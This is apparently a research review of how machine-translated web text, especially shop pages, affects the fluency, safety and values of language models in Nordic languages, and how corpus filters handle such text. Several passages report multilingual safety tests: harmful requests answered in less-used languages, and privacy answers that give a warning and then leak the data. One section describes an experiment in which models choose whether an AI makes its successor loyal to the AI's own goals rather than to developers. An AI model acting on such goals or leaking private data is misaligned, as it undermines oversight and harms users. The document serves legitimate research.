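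Reading all the pairs took each person 15 to 20 hours, so the researchers trained a program to score fluency. The program agreed with the readers 85.5% of the time when they had a clear preference. The table shows the program's scores for some well-known models, next to the models' results on two kinds of test that Norwegians designed. The writing score is the share of comparisons a model won against Llama 3.1 8B.

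| Model | Reading comprehension | Writing tasks | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 50.0 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 57.7 | 84.2 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 90.0 | 70.4 | 83.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.0 | 75.2 | 50.7 |

Qwen had the highest scores for comprehension and writing but the lowest for fluency. Another language model judged the writing tasks, and it evidently gave little weight to how natural the Norwegian was. A test suite designed by native speakers can therefore miss bad Norwegian if no native speaker reads the answers.

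On the same scale, the NorMistral chatbot trained without translated answers scored 92.2, and the one trained with them scored 85.7. The scoring program is a modified NorMistral, so it may be biased towards NorMistral models, but the human readers ranked the models in the same order. When a much smaller translation program supplied the training answers, the score fell to 68.2. That score may be too low, because the scoring program was trained to recognise bad Norwegian partly from the output of small programs of the same kind.

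Even a small amount of translated text had an effect. In another run, NorMistral trained on 1,000 example conversations and then learned from its own answers. Its final score was 94.2 when the examples were in English and 91.0 when they were machine translated into Norwegian. Kunz found the same weakness in Swedish models, which quickly lost much of their preference for idiomatic language when she tuned them on machine-translated instructions.

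### The English accent in other languages

Some signs of translation show up only across many texts, so readers who judge one text at a time can miss them. *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* (Guo, Conia and colleagues, 2024) compares how often each word occurs in Wikipedia and in models' own descriptions of 3,722 Wikipedia subjects, written in English, French and Chinese. Its measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when all the frequencies match. Two sets of human texts also differ somewhat, and Llama 3.1 exceeded that human baseline by 3.7 points in English, 7.3 in French and 7.4 in Chinese.

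Some of the difference came from sentence structure. English joins adjectives with "and", as in "blue and white", while Chinese often leaves the conjunction out. In samples of equal size, adjectives joined by a conjunction occurred 37 times in human English, 4 times in human Chinese and 22 times in Llama's Chinese.

*An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) measured translationese more directly, with a classifier trained to tell original speeches in the European Parliament from human translations. It relied on features such as word frequencies and sequences of word types, and identified 99.8% of German speeches correctly. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote 800 German texts in the same style, and the classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini's and 37.6% of Llama's as translated. In Spanish, the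 figures were 56.6% and 34.7%.

A native speaker who read a few of Gemini's German sentences marked none as translated, so these percentages don't mean that over half of its German is bad. The clues are often too subtle for a reader to notice, such as using *auch* ("also") less often than Germans do. The opening sentences that the models had to continue also seem to have been translated from English speeches with Google Translate, which could have pushed the models towards a translated style.

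Part of the effect might come from machine writing in general rather than from English. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with speeches by confirmed native speakers. The new classifier flagged almost none of the models' English but still flagged their German 18 to 26 percentage points more often.

### Do machine-translated web pages explain it?

Valentini and colleagues do not settle on a cause for their results. Translated text in the training data could explain them, but so could a model processing text partly in English internally, which would bring English patterns into its German. They also cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, who traced literal wording in models' translations to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model is trained to imitate example answers.

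Valentini and colleagues found less translationese in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish. This is modest evidence against machine-translated web pages as the main cause. If they were, translationese should be worst in smaller languages, where Thompson and colleagues found more translated text. The evidence is only modest because the Pashto classifier was less accurate than the others, and flexible word order in Greek and Pashto may hide English influence.

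Comparing neighbouring languages does not support it either. HPLT's readers marked far more Czech documents than Slovak ones as unnatural, yet the base version of Gemma 3 27B passed 96.2% of MultiBLiMP's Czech pairs and 95.7% of its Slovak pairs. The comparison is weak because the Czech readers disagreed a lot with each other, the pairs are easy, and Gemma's training data is not HPLT's.

AI Sweden's model is more informative. It came to prefer idiomatic Swedish much more often after training on extra Scandinavian text, even though that text presumably included some machine-translated pages. More text in the language therefore helped on balance, but the translated pages could still have done harm that the better pages outweighed.

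English can also affect a model's choices without any change to its training. When Kunz and colleagues gave models the English originals of the subtitle lines to translate, AI Sweden's base model preferred the idiomatic version in 43.0% of cases, down from 56.7%.

English-dominated training can't be the whole explanation, however. Qwen2 comes from a Chinese company and probably learned from more Chinese text than Llama 3.1 did, but Guo's study found that its Chinese vocabulary was further from human usage than Llama's. Guo and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained it on a lot of machine-generated text.

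Tokenisation, the way software splits words into pieces, is another possible cause. Jumelet and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when the correct form of a word was split into more pieces than the wrong form. This matters most in languages with many word endings, such as Finnish and Icelandic. Tokenisation could explain a wrong ending, but it is unlikely to explain a literal translation of an English idiom.

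Chat training lowers grammar scores too, by about three points on average in Jumelet's study. Translated instructions can't account for the whole drop, because English scores fall as well. Gemma 3 27B lost 5.4 points in Icelandic and 2.6 in English.

A model might also mix up Norwegian Bokmål and Danish, because they look so similar in writing. Danish pages labeled as Norwegian are probably not the main reason, since Oepen and colleagues report that at most 3% of Bokmål documents were in the wrong language. But a model that learns both languages correctly could still borrow from one while writing the other.

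Each explanation predicts something that the others don't.

| Possible cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Mostly English training text | A model trained only on English and on Swedish that Swedes wrote still produces English-sounding Swedish. |
| Translated instruction data | A model loses its preference for idiomatic Swedish when it trains on translated answers, but keeps it when it trains on answers by Swedes. |
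| Tokenisation | Errors cluster in words with many pieces, and become rarer when researchers retrain the model with a different tokeniser. |
| Confusion of Danish and Norwegian | The odd words in Norwegian output are ordinary Danish, such as *uge* for *uke* ("week"). |
| Machine-translated web pages | The base model already writes unnaturally, and improves when researchers replace only those pages with good text and train it again. |

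The last of these requires a controlled training experiment, but researchers could run a simpler check first. They could give a Swedish base model the opening lines of shop pages, news reports and forum posts, have it continue them, and ask Swedes to mark whatever sounds translated. If machine-translated commercial text is the cause, the shop pages should be much worse than the rest, whereas English-dominated training should affect all three.

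## Tests of model values and safety across languages

Translated web pages might affect a model's values and safety as well as its fluency. For example, a model could refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Danish, or describe family life to a Dane from an American point of view. Attributing these problems to machine-translated commerce text requires evidence for three claims. The first is that models behave differently across languages, the second is that pretraining text can shape a model's values, and the third is that machine-translated commerce text causes the differences. Several studies support the first claim, and a large experiment in English supports the second. None of these studies tested the third by comparing the values or safety of models trained with and without machine-translated commerce text.

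### Refusals and harmful answers

After pretraining, developers teach a model which requests to refuse, in a stage called safety training. In early 2025, government institutes from eight countries and the European Union checked how well this training works in languages other than English. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, but not in any Nordic language.

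The full test in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) had 699 prompts about privacy, copyright, violent crime, other crime and attempts to get around the safeguards. Human readers judged whether each answer was relevant and avoided enabling harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in most languages, including Mandarin and Japanese, were slightly lower than in English, but all were within about 10–15% of the English score.

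Privacy was an exception. One model's acceptability rate in English was about 8% below its best rate in another language, and the other model's was about 14% below. The 8% gap could be chance, because it compares English with the best of several languages, but the 14% gap is harder to explain that way. The English answers often opened with a warning and then gave the private information anyway.

These models are now old. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found only one later joint exercise by the institutes, from July 2025.

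Safeguards tend to be weaker in less-used languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that a small Llama model gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 harmful requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and none to 75 in English.

Many studies use another language model to judge the answers, which adds errors. When Vij and colleagues compared such a judge with their human readers, the two disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. These disagreement rates are as large as the gap between English and the other languages. The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer because it began with a warning.

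A model can also be too cautious in some languages and refuse harmless questions. This seems to be rare in recent commercial models, at least for medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) counted refusals among 400 answers in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 16 of the 3,600 questions (0.44%), 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused about two, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

### Toxic text in Swedish and Finnish

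For Nordic languages, the older research on toxic text is more useful. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave 62 models the openings of web documents and used a program called Perspective API to score how rude or disrespectful each continuation was, from 0 to 1. Swedish is the only Nordic language among the 17 they tested.

Toxicity was slightly higher in languages with less text. GPT-3.5, for example, averaged 0.197 in the languages with the most text and 0.216 in those with the least. But the multilingual models produced some of their most toxic output in Czech and some of their least toxic in Dutch, so the amount of text can't fully explain the differences.

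The Swedish test includes machine-translated prompts. Jain and colleagues took their prompts mainly from mC4, whose makers had removed pages containing words on a blocklist. Fewer than one in 10,000 of the sampled Swedish documents were toxic, so the researchers added about 70,000 prompts by machine-translating toxic text into Swedish and eight other languages. If these were split evenly among the nine languages, nearly a third of the 25,000 Swedish prompts are translations, and the Swedish result partly measures how models continue translated toxic text. The translated prompts don't explain the difference between Czech and Dutch, because both were among the nine languages.

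*FinGPT* (2023) reports that its Finnish models still produced some toxic content and that problems with bias remained. In the toxicity test, the models wrote with no prompt except a marker for the start of a new text, and a classifier checked the output. Finnish and Swedish scores are hard to compare, however, because, as *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) points out, tests of bias and toxicity don't transfer easily between languages.

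### Danish and Norwegian answers to value questions

The best evidence on model values in a Nordic language is for Danish. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked three Gemma models and three OpenAI models to write imagined survey answers from random people on topics such as work, family and religion. The prompts were in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese and named no country. For each topic, a program calculated the share of imagined people in favour. The researchers then checked whether the pattern across topics was closer to real survey answers from the United States or from countries where people speak the prompt's language.

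| Language of the prompt | Models closer to US values than to local values |
|---|---|
| English | 6 of 6 |
| Dutch | 5 of 6 |
| Danish | 3 of 6 |
| Portuguese | 0 of 6 |

In Danish, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Gemma model were among the models with a US tilt, and the later OpenAI models had less of a tilt. No model matched any population well. The highest correlations were around 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models' answers also varied more between repeated questions than the survey results did between repeated samples of people.

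Rystrøm and colleagues chose Danish and Dutch partly to find out where a model's values come from. Each is mainly the language of one country, so a model should give Danish answers in Danish if it learns its values from Danish pretraining text, and American answers if it learns them later, from mostly English chat and safety training. This reasoning assumes that Danes wrote the Danish text. If that text includes translated American pages, a model could learn American values from it too, so American-leaning answers in Danish could come from either stage of training.

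*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) used human-translated questions from the European Values Study to test language models in eight languages, including Norwegian. The researchers first tested more than thirty open models, then put 24 questions to the seven most consistent. They asked each question in 5,760 versions, which covered every order of the five answer options in every language, along with small changes in formatting.

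Even the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most frequent answer to a question only 59% of the time on average. Merging "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree" raised this to 77%. The model's answers hardly varied on whether employers should prefer men to women, but varied widely on whether having children is a duty. All seven models gave different answers in different languages, but only to certain questions. Researchers who ask each question once in Norwegian and once in English could therefore mistake the effect of answer order for a cultural difference.

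The translation of the questions seems to matter less. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' political answers in English, Spanish and French, using both official questionnaires and DeepL machine translations. The differences between languages were almost the same with either version (correlations of 0.94 or more). This suggests that bad translation of the questions doesn't fully explain the differences in survey answers. Nobody seems to have repeated the check in a Nordic language.

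The values that models express also differ between languages in ordinary use. Anthropic found that its Claude models expressed the most warmth in Arabic and Hindi and emphasised rigour most in English and Russian. The study covered more than 300,000 conversations from May 2026 in the 20 most common languages on Claude's website, according to The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*. Anthropic's four dimensions capture only a small part of the variation, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. The comparison also doesn't identify a cause.

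### Experiments that changed the pretraining text

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pretraining text about AI affects how a model behaves. It compared four English models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

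The models then chose between two actions in thousands of imagined situations. In one, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The researchers wrote the invented documents to match one of two sets of questions and kept the other set separate.

| Training text | Questions matched by the documents | Other questions |
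|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Part of the effect survived later training. After all four models received the same chat and safety training, the model with the good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. But the model with the added bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Undesirable pretraining text doesn't always leave a lasting effect, and may even make a fault easier to correct.

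Translated shop pages could realistically make up one per cent of training data, which would be about 500 million tokens in the Norwegian part of HPLT 3.0. However, Tice and colleagues added about 2,800 documents for each matched question, and every document described an AI in a similar situation and the choice it made. Shop pages don't describe how an assistant should behave, so if they affect values at all, the effect is probably much weaker per token.

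The closest Nordic experiment used books and newspapers. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, trained a Norwegian model with seven billion parameters and then continued its training on nine collections. One contained 4.7 billion words of books published in Norwegian translation. The tests included one for bias about groups such as religions and genders, and one for repeating common misconceptions.

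Across all the tests, only fiction lowered the average score, by 1.4%, so the translated books did no overall damage. Newspapers raised it by 6.4%. The results for bias and misconceptions are less clear, because the study's ranking table puts one of its four main models first on these tests, while the text puts another first.

Published translations have usually passed through a translator and an editor, so they are a poor stand-in for raw machine translation. All the models had also trained on web text from HPLT and a similar collection, including any translated shop pages in those collections, so comparing the models can't show the effect of those pages.

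### The simpler explanation

If a model is less safe in Danish than in English, the most likely reason is that its developers did most of the safety training in English. Rystrøm and colleagues note that Gemma's instruction data is mainly English. Safety research also favors English, according to a 2025 survey that *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) cites. A model that has seen thousands of refusals in English, and few in Danish, may refuse harmful requests less reliably in Danish.

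This would explain why Mandarin and Japanese also lagged behind English in the institutes' tests, even though native writers have produced huge amounts of text in both. Jain and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing two chat versions of the same Gemma model, both trained on English-only examples of preferred answers. One version was less toxic in English, and the other was less toxic in other languages. Both had the same pretraining, so later training must have caused the difference.

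English safety training doesn't explain all the differences between languages. It should have made English the safest language for privacy too, but it didn't. It also has little to do with how a model answers whether having children is a duty, although English chat training could affect such answers. The institutes' data might have shown whether a model with wider language support has smaller gaps, because one of their two models officially supports many languages and the other lists only English. However, Vij and colleagues didn't identify which model produced which results, so readers can't make this comparison.

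### How shop pages might change a model's behaviour

Machine-translated commerce text could still contribute, most plausibly by introducing norms from English-speaking countries. A translated American page on restaurant etiquette might tell Danish readers to tip 20%, which is not customary there. Enough pages like this could lead a model to treat American habits as normal when writing in Danish. But such advice comes from articles rather than product listings, and Thompson and colleagues found that opinion and conversation made up a much larger share of highly translated sentences than shopping did. Models also learn American norms directly from English text, which usually makes up most of their training data. Removing shop pages from the Danish training data would probably change little.

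A model trained on many Swedish sales pages might also pick up a promotional tone, praising products too readily or recommending a purchase when someone asks for neutral advice. This seems more likely in a base model than in a chatbot, because chat training teaches a new tone. Models can also learn to keep different kinds of text apart, as Mohri and colleagues found with shuffled documents, so a model may write like an advertisement only when the prompt looks like the start of one.

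Adult and gambling text deserves more attention in the Nordic languages, given how often phrases about sex and dating occur in their web corpora. A Finnish base model might continue an innocent sentence about massage with an escort advertisement, or a sentence about earning extra money with a link to a casino. The toxicity tests would mostly miss this, because an advertisement can be polite and still be inappropriate. English safety training is a weaker alternative explanation here, since it could explain why a chatbot fails to suppress such text but not why a base model produces it before any safety training.

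Finally, shop pages might crowd out what native writers say about sensitive subjects. For instance, abortion is much less contentious in Denmark than in the United States, and a model can learn this from Danish newspapers and forums but not from shop pages. Crowding out only matters if the amount of training on Danish is fixed. A developer who notices the problem can train for longer or repeat the better text, so the problem would mainly increase the computing power needed, with less lasting effect on the model's values.

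### A test that could separate the causes

The training experiment proposed earlier for fluency would also work for safety if researchers added safety training. They would train two copies of each pretrained model, one on English safety examples and the other on equivalent examples by native writers. Norwegian would suit this better than Swedish because it already has human-translated value questions and tests for bias and misconceptions.

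The table shows what the two explanations predict for the share of harmful answers in Norwegian. The percentages are invented.

| Pretraining text | Language of safety training | If English safety training is the cause | If translated shop pages are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shop pages | English | 12% | 4% |
| No shop pages | Norwegian | 4% | 4% |
| 30% shop pages | English | 12% | 12% |
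| 30% shop pages | Norwegian | 4% | 12% |

The real results would probably be less clear, because both causes could contribute. Researchers would need about 880 prompts per model, more than the institutes used, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 12% and 8%. Each model would need several training runs, as in the fluency experiment. Norwegian speakers should judge the answers.

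The researchers should test the models' values before and after safety training. If a tilt towards US values appears only afterwards, the pretraining text is unlikely to be the direct cause. Base models are hard to survey, and *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) covers only chat models because base models didn't keep to the answer format. Tice and colleagues reduced this problem by including a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions near the end of pretraining. The researchers could do this in the Norwegian experiment too, using the same questions for every model and none about values.

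Evaluators should then compare the answers with surveys from both Norway and the United States. EuroEval's *European Values Evaluation Pipeline* turns a model's survey answers into a single score for how well they match European values, but that score can't show whether the model has moved from Norwegian towards American opinions. Averages can also mislead because, according to *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), a model can agree well with people on average even though its answers to different questions don't fit together as people's do.

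Tone and adult content need separate tests. Native readers could count unprompted recommendations in answers to neutral questions about products, and check how base models continue ordinary sentences about massage, dating or money. The fluency experiment's extra models, trained on original sales text and on translated articles, would again help separate the effects of sales language from those of translation. If translated articles moved a model's opinions towards American ones and shop pages didn't, removing shop pages would not reverse that shift.

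## Tests of filters

Nearly all developers filter their web data, and they can filter out translated shop pages without knowing exactly how much harm those pages do. But few filters target translation. Most remove machine-translated commercial text only by accident, because the page is also short, repetitive, garbled or uneducational. The table lists the main methods, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

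| Filter | What it measures | Aimed at translation? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on HTML | Tags left by translation plug-ins | Yes |
| Rules on text | Length, repetition, common words | No |
| Document scores | Several such signals combined | No |
| Register labels | Kind of text | One label of 25 |
| Classifiers for bad text | Garbled text, wrong language, stray menus | No |
| Classifiers for good text | Educational value or similar | No |
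| Translation detectors | Traces of machine translation | Yes |
| Matching across languages | Copies of a sentence in other languages | Yes |

The HTML rules take little compute and target machine-translated pages directly, but they catch only pages that a plug-in translated. If a shop stores its translated catalogue in its own database, its pages do not contain the tags that the rules look for. The HPLT project applied a rule of this kind to its 2.0 release, and the project's readers still marked about 10% of the texts as unnatural.

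### Rules and thresholds

A rule that suits English may not suit Finnish, whose words are much longer. Penedo and colleagues therefore tested five ways of adapting the limits in their English rules to other languages. They trained 207 models for this, each on 29 billion tokens in one of nine languages.

For the repetition rules, the best method calculated how many standard deviations the English limit lies above the English average, then set the new limit the same number of standard deviations above the average for the other language's crawled pages. This could make the filter more lenient in a language with a lot of spam, though Penedo and colleagues don't report whether this happened. In a hypothetical example, if an average of 10% of a page's text is repeated and the standard deviation is 5 points, a limit two standard deviations above the average is 20%. If repetitive catalogues raise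 the average to 13% and the standard deviation to 8 points, the limit rises to 29%, and a page with 25% repetition would stay in the corpus.

The other limits come mostly from Wikipedia. For one group of rules, the researchers chose limits that would discard 10% of a language's Wikipedia text. Spam can't loosen these limits, but every page is compared with encyclopedia text. The list of common words also depends on clean source text. In some languages, Wikipedia contained so much English that English words ended up on the list.

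Filtering improved benchmark scores in all nine languages. The finished corpus was also tested in 14 languages, none of them Nordic. In 11 of the 14, it produced better models than earlier multilingual collections, although some expert-built collections for a single language did better still.

Oepen and colleagues compared four corpora in seven languages, including Finnish and Norwegian. On average, models trained on HPLT 3.0 did better than models trained on FineWeb's data. Models trained on MADLAD-400, an older and smaller collection from Google, did best, which Oepen and colleagues say needs further study. One possible reason is that the older web contained less spam, but the corpora differ in too many ways to tell.

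### Document scores

HPLT's scoring program combines many weak signals into one score, whereas a rule accepts or rejects a page outright. HPLT 3.0 sorts its documents into levels from 5 to 10, so developers can choose their own cut-off.

To test the scores, Oepen and colleagues trained three Spanish models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One was trained on the highest-scored text, one on the lowest-scored and one on a random sample. The low-scored text produced a clearly worse model, but the high-scored text was not clearly better than the random sample. The researchers think the highest-scored text may have been too uniform. The results in French were similar.

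The scores are therefore more useful for discarding the worst pages than for picking the best. The test can't be repeated in this form for a smaller language. The Spanish corpus has 658 billion tokens, so 100 billion is about its top 15%. The top 15% of the Norwegian corpus is about 8 billion tokens, so a model would have to go through them more than 12 times to train on 100 billion.

The jacket page would probably get a middling score. Its English attributes lower the score, because the program checks whether each passage is in the same language as the whole document. A shop with a better translation program would translate the attributes too, and its page would score higher but be no more useful as training text.

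### Register labels

HPLT's register labels allow a more specific filter. A developer could drop every page labelled as machine translated, every page labelled as selling something, or only pages with both labels.

Dropping all sales pages is the most thorough option but also the most wasteful. In the Danish part of HPLT 3.0, 33% of documents are labelled as persuasive text, and most of these probably sell something. If 8% of all documents are machine-translated commerce text and all of those have this label, a developer who dropped every labelled document would lose about three untranslated pages for every translated one.

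Removing only pages with both labels would keep most well-written shop pages, but it would miss fluent translations, since the classifier learned the machine-translation label largely from Finnish pages with obvious errors. It would also miss the worst translations, which the annotators labelled only as machine translated. Nobody has reported the precision or recall of either option in a Nordic language. In English, Myntti and colleagues trained a better model on a chosen combination of registers than on the unfiltered mix, so selecting by register can work in principle.

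### A classifier for garbled Danish and Swedish

The scandi-fine-web-cleaner classifier is a filter made for Danish and Swedish web text and trained on the volunteers' labels from FineWeb-C. Its developer says it can process the more than 43 million Danish documents in FineWeb2 with little computing power (van Strien, 2025, *Introducing scandi-fine-web-cleaner*). The Hugging Face model card lists a precision of 95.2% and a recall of 70.2%.

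Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents, of which 10,000 are unwanted. If both figures held, the result would be as follows.

| | Unwanted | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 7,018 | 351 |
| Kept | 2,982 | 89,649 |

The classifier would remove about 7,370 documents, some 350 of them wrongly, and the unwanted share would fall from 10% to 3.2%.

However, precision depends on how common unwanted documents are, and they made up about 14% of the test set. The share of good documents that the classifier wrongly flags is more likely to stay the same across corpora. The published scores are consistent with a test in which the classifier flagged 42 documents, 40 of them correctly, and missed 17 unwanted ones. That would mean it wrongly flagged 2 of the 343 good documents, or 0.6%. At that rate, it would wrongly remove about 520 of the 90,000 good documents instead of 350.

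Two errors are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 2.1%, so the filter could discard anywhere from about 60 to 1,900 good documents. Recall is uncertain too, with an interval from 57% to 81%.

The more serious limitation is that "unwanted" here means garbled or in the wrong language, so the 3.2% doesn't include readable translations of product pages. The classifier may keep nearly all of these. The model card calls the classifier a demo.

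Judging quality in a broader sense is harder. The classifier *fineweb-swe_latn-quality-transformer*, which sorts Swedish text into high and low quality, was 71% accurate on 178 documents, according to its model card. As a filter on those documents, it would have removed 90, of which 17 were high quality, and kept 88, of which 35 (40%) were low quality.

### Choosing lines instead of pages

Some filters remove parts of a page. Norlund and colleagues built one for SWEb, their corpus of Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic. Annotators marked the lines of main content in 1,380 web pages. A model trained on most of these pages then classified every line in the crawl. Its F1 score was 87% on the 100 pages held back for testing.

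Many of the pages were product pages. Under the guidelines, annotators kept their text only if the description had at least three complete sentences. This rule removes bare listings in any language, whether or not they were translated. It would keep the jacket page because that page has paragraphs on fabric and washing.

After extraction, SWEb needs only four simple rules. One of them measures the variety of words in a document with

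*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is each word's share of the document, and discards documents with *H* below 3. With natural logarithms, a document needs at least 21 different words to pass. Spam that repeats a handful of keywords fails, but almost any normal product description passes.

Norlund and colleagues ran their SWEb pipeline and FineWeb's on the same pages from two crawls. SWEb's kept 25.2 billion tokens, about 60% more than FineWeb's 15.8 billion. They call the additional text high quality because models with 1.8 billion parameters did equally well on the Swedish fill-in-the-blank test when trained on either version. This is good evidence that the looser filter did no harm, but weaker evidence that the extra tokens helped, because the model trained on FineWeb's version got the same score by going through its smaller corpus 1.6 times. Some of SWEb's tokens are also formatting marks,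 which FineWeb's plain text doesn't have.

Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, also filter by line, but use a language model's judgements instead of human ones. They had GPT-4o mini label the lines of 20,000 English documents, then trained a small classifier on those labels. Their reason was that ordinary filtering rules often miss bad text and remove good text.

Line filters could make translated shop pages harder to find. In the jacket example, a good line filter would delete "Closure type: Zipper" and keep the translated sentences. That would remove the most visible sign of machine translation, so later filters and human readers would be more likely to accept the page.

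### Classifiers that pick out good pages

Other classifiers start from examples of good text. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, used exam questions, instructions and chatbot conversations as good examples, and random FineWeb2 pages as bad ones. They tested three methods:

- FastText, a fast classifier based on words and word pairs.
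- A small neural network that works on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text.
- A similarity score, which compares a page's embedding with those of 8,192 good examples.

They then trained models with a billion parameters on the selected pages. In the best-known result, such a model matched the unfiltered baseline's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after as little as 15% of the training tokens. This saving in training time applies to languages with a lot of text, where the filter kept only the best 10% of pages. It doesn't apply to Danish, which had no MMLU test in the study.

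For Danish, the researchers kept 65% of the pages, because a stricter filter would have left fewer than the 70 billion tokens they wanted. The table shows the Danish results after 119 billion tokens of training. Random guessing would score about 25% on each test.

| Danish training text | ARC | HellaSwag | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2, no further filter | 25.6% | 47.5% | 32.9% |
| FastText | 27.3% | 47.5% | 31.9% |
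| Neural network | 26.5% | 48.5% | 32.9% |
| Similarity score | 28.2% | 49.5% | 33.3% |

The gains are small. The ARC and HellaSwag scores appear to come from 1,000 questions each, so the neural network's lead over the baseline is about ten questions on each test. With only one training run per method, chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

The similarity score did best in Danish, but across all five languages in the study it ranked slightly below using no filter. Its English results suggest that it filters commercial text poorly. Of 10,000 English pages, it gave the highest score to an advertisement for renting rubbish containers. The neural network, by contrast, gave its lowest score to a list of personalised wedding gifts and its highest to a short encyclopedia entry on a county in Iran.

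The Danish classifiers had a further weakness because the carefully made collections contained too few Danish examples. The researchers had to rely on the Aya Collection, which they describe as AI-generated samples without any guarantee of quality. If those samples read like translations, the classifiers may have learned to prefer translationese.

Danish scores improved more when Messmer and colleagues trained a single model on all five languages. With filtered text, the model scored 29.2% on ARC and 37.0% on Belebele in Danish, compared with 26.0% and 33.1% with unfiltered text. Much of this gain may come from the stricter filtering of the German, French and Chinese text, since the Danish text was the same as before. A developer with little Danish text might therefore gain more from filtering the text in larger languages than from filtering the Danish text more strictly.

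The second large project is JQL, described in *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen people rated the educational value of 511 English web pages from 0 to 5. The team machine-translated the pages into 35 languages, including Danish, Swedish, Finnish, Icelandic and both forms of Norwegian, and used them to find the language models whose ratings were closest to the human ratings. The three best models then rated up to 500,000 real web pages per language, and the team trained small classifiers to imitate their ratings. With these classifiers, one A100 graphics processor can rate about 11,000 pages a minute, so rating all 43 million Danish pages in FineWeb2 would take around 65 hours.

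The researchers then trained two-billion-parameter models in 13 of the languages. They included a page only if all three classifiers ranked it high enough.

| Pages that each classifier accepts | Tokens kept, compared with FineWeb2's rules | Final benchmark result, compared with FineWeb2's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Top 40% | +4.8% | +4.6% |
| Top 30% | −15.8% | +7.2% |

The first row shows that a better filter doesn't have to leave less text, which is encouraging for mid-resource languages. However, the results are averages over 13 languages, and the benchmarks are translated English tests.

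JQL would probably reject the jacket page because it has little educational value, and it would reject a well-written Swedish jacket page for the same reason. It can't be expected to recognise translation, because its embeddings are meant to be nearly the same for a text and its translation. Ali and colleagues count it as a success when a classifier rates a translated page as people rated the English original. A machine-translated article on maintaining a boat engine would therefore get about the same score as the original.

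Both projects keep a fixed share of pages, so if bad pages are common, some will get through. If 40% of a Danish corpus were bad and the filter kept 65% of the pages, bad pages equal to at least 5% of the original corpus would remain, even with a perfect ranking.

### Detectors of machine translation

A detector trained to recognise machine translation has the right target, but it must also work on translation programs it has never seen. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* tests this. The researchers trained two small language models, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, on legal text translated into English and Spanish. The training data contained 60,000 human translations and 60,000 machine translations produced by four open models. The test also included medical and conversational text, and translations by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

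The table shows results for English passages of up to 300 tokens. The last column is calculated from the study's other figures.

| Text | Detector | Found, known systems | Found, new systems | Human translations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | mDeBERTa | 94% | 85% | 30% |
| Legal | XLM-R | 62% | 54% | 27% |
| Medical | mDeBERTa | 84% | 75% | 32% |
| Medical | XLM-R | 99% | 93% | 24% |
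| Conversational | mDeBERTa | 74% | 65% | 18% |
| Conversational | XLM-R | 99% | 92% | 36% |

Recall fell by 6 to 9 points on new systems, which might be acceptable, but false alarms are a much bigger problem for filtering. Suppose 10% of a corpus is machine translated, and a developer filters it with XLM-R, which performs as well as it did on medical text, one of the better rows in the table. The filter would remove nearly all of the translations but also 24% of the other pages, so about 70% of the pages it removed would not be machine translated.

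The study includes no Nordic languages and no shop pages. The detectors might do better on Danish web text, because the study compared machine translations with human translations, and machine translations are probably easier to tell from original writing. But product descriptions are short, and the detectors need context. Both did little better than guessing on single sentences from the medical texts.

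Chatbots are no substitute for a dedicated filter. Without examples, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini recognised only 14–30% of the English machine translations, and providing examples didn't reliably help. They tended to label fluent text as human-written.

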